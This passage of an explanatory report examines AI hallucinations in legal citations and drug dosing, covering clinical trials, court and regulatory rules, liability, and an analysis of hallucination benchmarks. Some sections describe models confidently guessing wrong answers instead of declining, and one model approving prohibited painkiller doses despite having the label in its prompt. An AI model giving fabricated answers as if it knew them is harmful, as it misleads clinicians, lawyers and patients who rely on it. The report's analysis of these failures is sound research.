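| Pharmacist alone | 46% | about 44% | 52% |
| Model alone | 51% | 52% | 35% |
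| Pharmacist with model | 61% | 66% | 57% |

The combination did best, but the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.38). The study included only six pharmacists, so it could easily have missed a real benefit or found an apparent one by chance.

The researchers in this study planted human errors in the prescriptions, so the results suggest that a model may help a pharmacist catch a doctor's mistake. They don't show how often a pharmacist catches the model's mistakes. Measuring that would require planting errors in the model's reviews, as the trial in Pakistan did.

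The pharmacists found 52 percent of the dosing errors when working alone but only 43 percent with the model, which gives some reason for concern. Ong and colleagues note that dosing practice differs between places and that the model may not have reflected the most current guidelines. If the model's reviews led pharmacists to accept wrong doses, that would be automation bias, but the difference is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

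A much larger trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, also used a model to check clinicians. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and judged 92 percent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 percent of these encounters, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent, which suggests that they can also trust a model too little. The trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use, but its estimate was imprecise (odds ratio 0.86, confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55).

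### What lawyers have to verify

Lawyers had to check their citations long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal civil case certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The rule makes no exception for text written by software or by a junior colleague.

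In July 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied lawyers' existing duties, including competence, confidentiality and supervision, to generative AI. Bad Faith's *What New York actually decided about AI in legal practice* notes that the opinion also covers fees and communication with clients. How much checking it expects depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory because state authorities discipline lawyers.

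Courts have since added their own rules, which differ widely. Among federal courts, the Northern District of Texas requires filers to disclose AI use on the first page of a brief, while the Western District of North Carolina prohibits AI in filings, according to Yeary (2026). The Eastern District of Texas originally required only people without lawyers to verify AI output, but extended the rule to everyone in October 2025 after seeing more filings with unverified material, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. Under a New York state court rule that took effect in June 2026, lawyers don't have to disclose AI use but must independently ensure that their filings contain no fabricated material, according to the New York Unified Court System's *Effective June 1, 2026, the New York State Unified Court System* (2026).

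Florida replaced differing local orders with one statewide rule, which took effect on June 15, 2026. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), everyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited." Judges may punish a violation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, but they must first give the signer notice and a chance to respond. Florida's courts may no longer require anyone to disclose AI use.

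Signers vouch for the grounds of their argument only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief," but the clause about authorities has no such qualification. An honest mistake could therefore violate that clause, although sanctions are optional.

The same clause is less clear about misgrounded citations. A judge might find that such authorities aren't "accurately cited," or might treat citing them as a breach of the older requirement to have good grounds.

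On November 20, 2026, the federal appeals court in Denver announced that, from the start of 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). Under the rule, the court can strike a document that doesn't comply, treat the affected argument as waived or impose financial penalties.

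In *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, the New York lawyer Black (2026) argues that such rules are redundant because lawyers should have been reading their cases all along, briefs contained wrong citations before AI, and courts should punish incompetence under the existing rules. This argument is persuasive as applied to lawyers, but most people who file invented citations in the United States have no lawyer, and a plain statement above the signature line may be the first warning they get.

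The leading English judgment is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025). The High Court heard it together with a case in which a solicitor had relied on his client's research and 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them, as must lawyers who rely on someone else's research. They said guidance alone was not enough and called on heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take practical measures. Possible consequences range from public criticism to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

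False citations continued after the judgment. The British tracker listed 76 cases on September 3, 2026, according to *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026), and 100 eight weeks later. But a lawyer's professional duties don't apply to people representing themselves, and the *Guardian* report quoted by guestposter attributes most of the year's cases to them, often in employment tribunals.

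### Do sanctions deter?

The number of recorded cases doesn't show whether sanctions work. It rose while far more people were using AI, so the rise doesn't prove that sanctions failed. Henderson reports that Charlotin attributes the apparent fall in 2026 to better models and greater awareness of hallucinations. Publicity about sanctions may have contributed to that awareness, but nobody has measured by how much.

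The count includes only errors that a court writes about. A new rule can increase this count while reducing errors, because judges and opponents start looking harder.

Fines may be a weak deterrent. The typical fine for an American lawyer is about $3,000. If the chance of being caught were 5 percent, the expected fine would be $150, less than most lawyers charge for an hour. That calculation leaves out suspension, embarrassment and lost clients, which probably matter more to a large firm than the fine. It also assumes that lawyers know the citations are unverified and weigh the risk, but many of those caught say they trusted the tool.

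Researchers could measure deterrence by checking every citation in random samples of filings, including citations that nobody challenged. They would need samples from before and after a new rule, both from courts that adopted it and from similar courts that did not. Suppose the share of false citations fell from 2 to 1 percent in a court with the rule and from 2 to 1.4 percent in a comparable court without it. Better models and general awareness would explain about 0.6 points of the first court's fall, and the rule would explain the other 0.4.

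The new rule in Denver is a good one to study because researchers can still sample briefs filed before it takes effect in January. They should count lawyers and self-represented people separately and record how many of each group's filings involved AI. Otherwise, a change in who uses AI could be mistaken for an effect of the rule.

### When dosing software is a medical device

No comparable rule requires a doctor to certify that a chatbot's dose is correct. Medical regulators mainly control products, and whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for.

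In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
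- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A program that shows a pharmacist the label's 15 mg/kg dose, the child's weight and the multiplication could meet these conditions. A model that gives a dose from memory would have trouble meeting the last condition, because its explanation may not describe how it produced the dose. Software that recommends doses directly to patients doesn't qualify for this exemption, because its users are not professionals.

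The last condition also assumes that a professional who can review a recommendation will do so. The trial in Pakistan casts doubt on this, since doctors could consult other sources and still followed planted errors. The FDA discussed automation bias in its 2022 guidance on the exemption, then relaxed that guidance in January 2026. It said it would generally not enforce device requirements against otherwise exempt software for giving a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, which could be the case for many doses.

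The European Union also starts from the maker's intended purpose. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions is generally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A wrong dose of many hospital drugs could do either. Software that only stores documents or performs simple searches generally falls outside the regulation, so an electronic drug reference may not need this assessment.

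The EU's AI Act will add requirements for many of these devices, but not before August 2027. It will require that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since the doctors in Pakistan still showed this bias after 20 hours of training.

General-purpose chatbots largely fall outside both systems if their makers don't offer them for diagnosis or treatment. A hospital may therefore buy a dosing program that an outside body has examined, while its doctors can still ask ChatGPT for the same dose. Regulators control how companies market a product more than how doctors use it.

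### Who is liable for a wrong dose

A clinician who orders a wrong dose usually remains responsible for it. In an American malpractice case, the court asks whether the clinician acted with reasonable care, and following a chatbot is not a defense in itself. A hospital may also be liable for its employees' negligence or for introducing an unsafe system. Liability gives clinicians a reason to check the model's answer, but it also puts the risk on people who can't inspect the model and may have only minutes to review what it wrote.

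Claims against the developer are harder to predict. American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A patient would also have to show that the model's answer, and not the doctor's decision to follow it, caused the injury. If the developer warned users in its terms of use not to rely on the chatbot for medical advice, it could also cite that warning in its defense.

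European law is about to become more favorable to patients. A new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or that it caused the harm, courts can presume either one when the patient shows that it is likely. However, the directive does not treat information as a product, so developers may argue that a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer is only information.

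## Does scale or missing calibration explain the errors better?

How long courts and hospitals will need these checks depends on why the errors persist. If models are still too small or were trained on too little data, the next few generations should remove most of the errors. But if the problem is that their confidence doesn't match their accuracy, a much larger model could answer far more questions correctly and still fabricate answers to the rest.

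### What each explanation predicts

If insufficient scale explains the errors, larger models should make fewer confident errors. This could happen just because they can answer more questions correctly, which leaves fewer to guess at. A stronger claim is that larger models also get better at detecting the questions they can't answer, so they guess at a smaller share of those.

If missing calibration is the problem, models that know about the same number of facts should differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know an answer, because that would depend on how their developers trained them. If such models all guessed equally often, calibration would explain little.

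If models fail to weigh evidence, they should still make errors when the right source is in the prompt. Some errors do persist in this way. For example, GPT-5.4-mini approved prohibited painkiller doses even though its prompt included the label facts. The scores below come from a test of recall without documents, which can't detect this failure, so they are evidence only about scale and calibration.

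The explanations are compatible. To invent a dose, a model must lack the right one and answer anyway, so either more knowledge or declining to answer would prevent the error.

### Separating knowledge from guessing

Two of the rates defined earlier are connected by a simple equation:

$$\text{error rate} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{hallucination rate}$$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gives wrong answers to half of the other 20, and declines to answer the rest. Its error rate is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10 percent. Its developer could halve the error rate by raising accuracy to 90 percent, or by getting the model to guess at only a quarter of the questions it can't answer.

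The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds whichever explanation is right. It is useful for comparing two models because it shows how much of the difference between their error rates comes from knowledge and how much from guessing.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The benchmark AA-Omniscience reports both numbers. In its current version, 1.1, each model answers 3,000 private questions once and without tools, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

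Jackson and colleagues built the first version, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law and health. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. For example, many cases have addressed "remoteness of damage" in contract law, so GPT-5 narrowed a question about them to the case that the Privy Council decided in 2020. Answers must be short and exact, such as the county that contained the farm in a 1963 Arkansas case.

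The prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

The benchmark's questions avoid page numbers and publishing details, although those on law may ask for a section of a statute. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the volume and page numbers that models easily invent in case citations, and it isn't a test of dosing.

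In the first version, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law and Grok 4 had the best in health. Jackson and colleagues compared the fields by scoring the models relative to one another, so these rankings don't show how often any model was wrong about law or health. They also warn against using the 600 public questions for such comparisons, because each field has too few.

For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Net scores fell by two points on average. The difference is small for most models, but scores from the two versions shouldn't be mixed because the questions differ.

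### What current models do when they don't know

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67, both the highest of any model. The net score is accuracy minus the error rate, so about 12 answers in 100 are wrong. Those 12 are among the 21 in 100 that are not correct, which makes the hallucination rate about 57 percent. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51 to 63 percent.

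Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon an accuracy of 58 percent, ten points above Gemini 4 Argon. It gives Claude Opus 5.5 a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50 percent. Putting these two figures into the equation gives an accuracy of about 65 percent.

All the numbers in this table refer to version 1.1, and many are calculations from rounded scores:

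| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 knows far more than Argon but gives nearly six times as many wrong answers. The equation splits that ratio in two:

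$$\frac{0.21}{0.52} \times \frac{0.57}{0.04} \approx 0.4 \times 14 \approx 5.8$$

Fable's greater knowledge alone would have cut its errors to 40 percent of Argon's. But Fable also guesses more often when it can't answer a question, which multiplied its errors by about 14 (between 11 and 18, allowing for rounding). Fable would give fewer than one wrong answer in 100 if it guessed as rarely as Argon on the questions it can't answer, while Argon would give about 30 in 100 if it guessed as often as Fable.

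The calibration explanation predicts this, although a fair test needs models with about the same amount of knowledge. In version 1, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39 percent of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64 and 81 percent. That works out at 39 wrong answers per 100 questions for Grok 4 and 49 for GPT-5. In version 1.1, Carbon and Opus 5.5 were only about seven points apart in accuracy, but Opus 5.5 gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

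A model could get a low hallucination rate without good calibration by declining questions at random. Argon can't be doing that. About 96 percent of its answers are right, ignoring the partly right ones. If it declined at random, answering every question would also give it a score of about 96 percent, and no model on the test comes near that. Argon must be able to distinguish, to a useful degree, the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

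Nobody outside Google can say how many right answers Argon withholds, and that number would matter a good deal to a hospital choosing between Argon and Carbon.

The questions Fable 5.2 can't answer correctly may also be more likely to draw a guess than the ones Argon can't. A model trained on a little text about almost every subject will often recognize a name but lack the fact asked for, and a familiar name can make a model less likely to decline. Some of the gap in hallucination rates could therefore be a side effect of broader knowledge. If so, scale would raise the hallucination rate even while it reduced the number of errors.

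### Do larger models guess less?

Developers of open models publish their models' sizes, so results can be compared by size. In version 1, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size but that larger models did not consistently hallucinate at lower rates. Two Nvidia models, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, had better net scores than others as large or larger. At the benchmark's launch, Jackson and colleagues reported that the older Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate of 51 percent was among the lowest.

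Zhou and colleagues had seen something similar in older models. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), they compared successive GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models. Early models often avoided questions. Later models, which were larger and had more post-training, did so less and gave sensible-looking wrong answers much more often. This counts against the idea that scale alone teaches a model to recognize its limits, but it doesn't show that scale caused the extra guessing, because size and post-training often changed together. Post-training is a plausible cause because it teaches models to be helpful.

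The same difficulty affects every comparison between companies, because their models differ in training text and post-training as well as size. Outsiders don't know the size of most leading models. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, notes that Google did not disclose how many parameters Carbon has.

Comparing one model at two settings avoids these problems. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11 percent on high reasoning and 4 percent on medium. The settings change how much the model reasons before it answers, but not its size or training, so the hallucination rate can nearly triple with no change in scale. Longer reasoning may more often turn up a plausible candidate, which the model then gives as its answer, but the scores aren't enough to confirm this.

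By contrast, lowering Fable 5.2's reasoning setting from max to high reduces its accuracy from 79 to 77 percent and its net score from 67 to 64, but its hallucination rate stays at about 57 percent. The extra reasoning helped Fable find a few more right answers without making it noticeably more or less willing to guess.

### What only more knowledge can do

The case for scale is still strong. If a model keeps guessing at 57 percent of the questions it can't answer, raising its accuracy from 48 to 79 percent cuts its error rate from 30 to 12 percent without any improvement in calibration.

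Knowledge also gives users answers, which abstention cannot. Suppose a doctor asks 100 questions as hard as those in the benchmark, accepts every answer and looks up whatever the model declines to answer. Argon would give the doctor about two wrong answers and leave about 50 questions to look up, while Fable 5.2 would give about 12 wrong answers and leave about nine to look up. Argon is much safer, but the doctor has to look up far more answers.

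A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP," which in software usually means Model Context Protocol. A model that has never learned this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. Similarly, "MS" in a drug order can stand for morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate. A model that picks the wrong drug will fetch the wrong label and give the wrong dose, even if it copies the label accurately.

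The scale argument is weakest on rare facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents relevant to each question in several trivia sets, and found that models answered more accurately when there were more relevant documents. Retraining a model without some of these documents made it less accurate on the questions they concerned, so the relationship was not just a coincidence. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the team estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to be competitive on questions with little support in the training text.

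The models in that study are far behind today's. Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on questions meant for experts, a sign of how much a model can now recall. Jackson and colleagues suggest that size may explain why Grok 4 led on accuracy in version 1, since Elon Musk had said it has 3 trillion parameters. But facts remain harder than reasoning even for the strongest models. HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 very difficult exam questions, is half reasoning and half knowledge. Opus 5.5 got 78 percent of the reasoning questions right but only 58 percent of the knowledge questions, and GPT-6 Astra got 78 and 50 percent. More text also usually brings new singletons.

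### Good scores for saying little

A model that never answered would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate alone doesn't make a model good. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model with about 1.7 billion parameters, judging by its name, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8 percent. By the equation, it gives wrong answers to at most 8 percent of the questions, fewer than Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models in the world.

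This only weakly supports the calibration explanation. Artificial Analysis doesn't give the small model's accuracy alongside its hallucination rate, but if the model got 5 percent of the questions right, it would get about 7.6 percent wrong and decline nearly all the rest. Six in ten of its answers would be wrong, so a user would have no reason to trust any of them.

In a real example from Version 1, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model tested, 26 percent, and an accuracy of 16 percent. By the equation, it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, less than half as many as GPT-5's 49. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers because it answered fewer questions. About 58 percent of the answers it did give were wrong, compared with about 56 percent of GPT-5's. (Both calculations leave out partly correct answers.)

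The net score only partly guards against this. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth if added to the 36 models in the first version. Jackson and colleagues point out this flaw and suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for each error. Models that guess with moderate success would then rank above one that always declines.

A larger penalty makes more sense for a hospital. The next table applies the earlier penalties to the version 1.1 results. At a penalty of 3, for example, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 3 × 12 = 43.

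| Penalty for each error | Fable 5.2 | Carbon (high) | Argon (high) | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 58 | 48 | 0 |
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| 3 | about 43 | about 44 | about 42 | 0 |
| 9 | about −29 | about 17 | about 29 | 0 |

Fable 5.2 is clearly the best source if a wrong answer loses only as many points as a right one gains. At a penalty of 3, the three models are too close to rank. At a penalty of 9, which might suit a drug dose, Argon leads and Fable 5.2 scores worse than a model that answers no questions. The prompt did not state these penalties. If it had, Fable 5.2 might have declined more questions.

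Artificial Analysis combines the numbers differently in its overall index of model ability, where accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10 percent and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5 percent. Fable 5.2 would earn about 10.0 of those 15 points, Carbon about 10.3 and Argon about 9.6. Fable's large lead in net score disappears, even though the answers are the same, because the index places a different value on errors. A model that declined every question would get 5 points.

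Such rules may influence what developers build. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published when the model appeared, attributed Argon's gains on an earlier version of the index partly to fewer hallucinations. Carbon was later ten points more accurate than Argon, but its hallucination rate was 11 percent, compared with Argon's 4 percent. As a result, Carbon's error rate was roughly double Argon's, although its net score was better. A user who wanted the fewest wrong answers would have been better off staying with Argon.

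### The GPT-6 Astra figure

Developers also publish hallucination rates of their own, and these can be harder to interpret. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a table of test results that included an internal hallucination benchmark. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page:

| Copy of the page | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
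|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

Astra hallucinated about a third as often as the older model by the first set of figures, and closer to a fifth as often by the second. A later copy of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* still lists rates of 4.2 and 12.2 percent.

OpenAI told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers would represent its best estimate. An engineer at another company said last-minute changes are common at launches. There is no need to assume bad faith, but a variation of a few percentage points is as large as the entire figure for Astra.

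Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report on the model gives almost no details about this test, not even the number of questions. Chance alone could easily explain the difference between 4.2 and 2 percent if the test had 200 questions, but almost certainly not if it had 3,000, in which case the change would have to come from the model's settings or the grading.

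Artificial Analysis gives Astra a hallucination rate of 50 percent. This is compatible with OpenAI's 4.2 percent, because the questions differ and the denominators may too. OpenAI's figure may be a share of all answers, as is usual in its publications. If so, a model that answered 92 percent of questions correctly, answered 4 percent wrongly and declined to answer the other 4 percent would have an error rate of about 4 percent, but a hallucination rate of 50 percent if that rate counted only the questions it didn't answer correctly.
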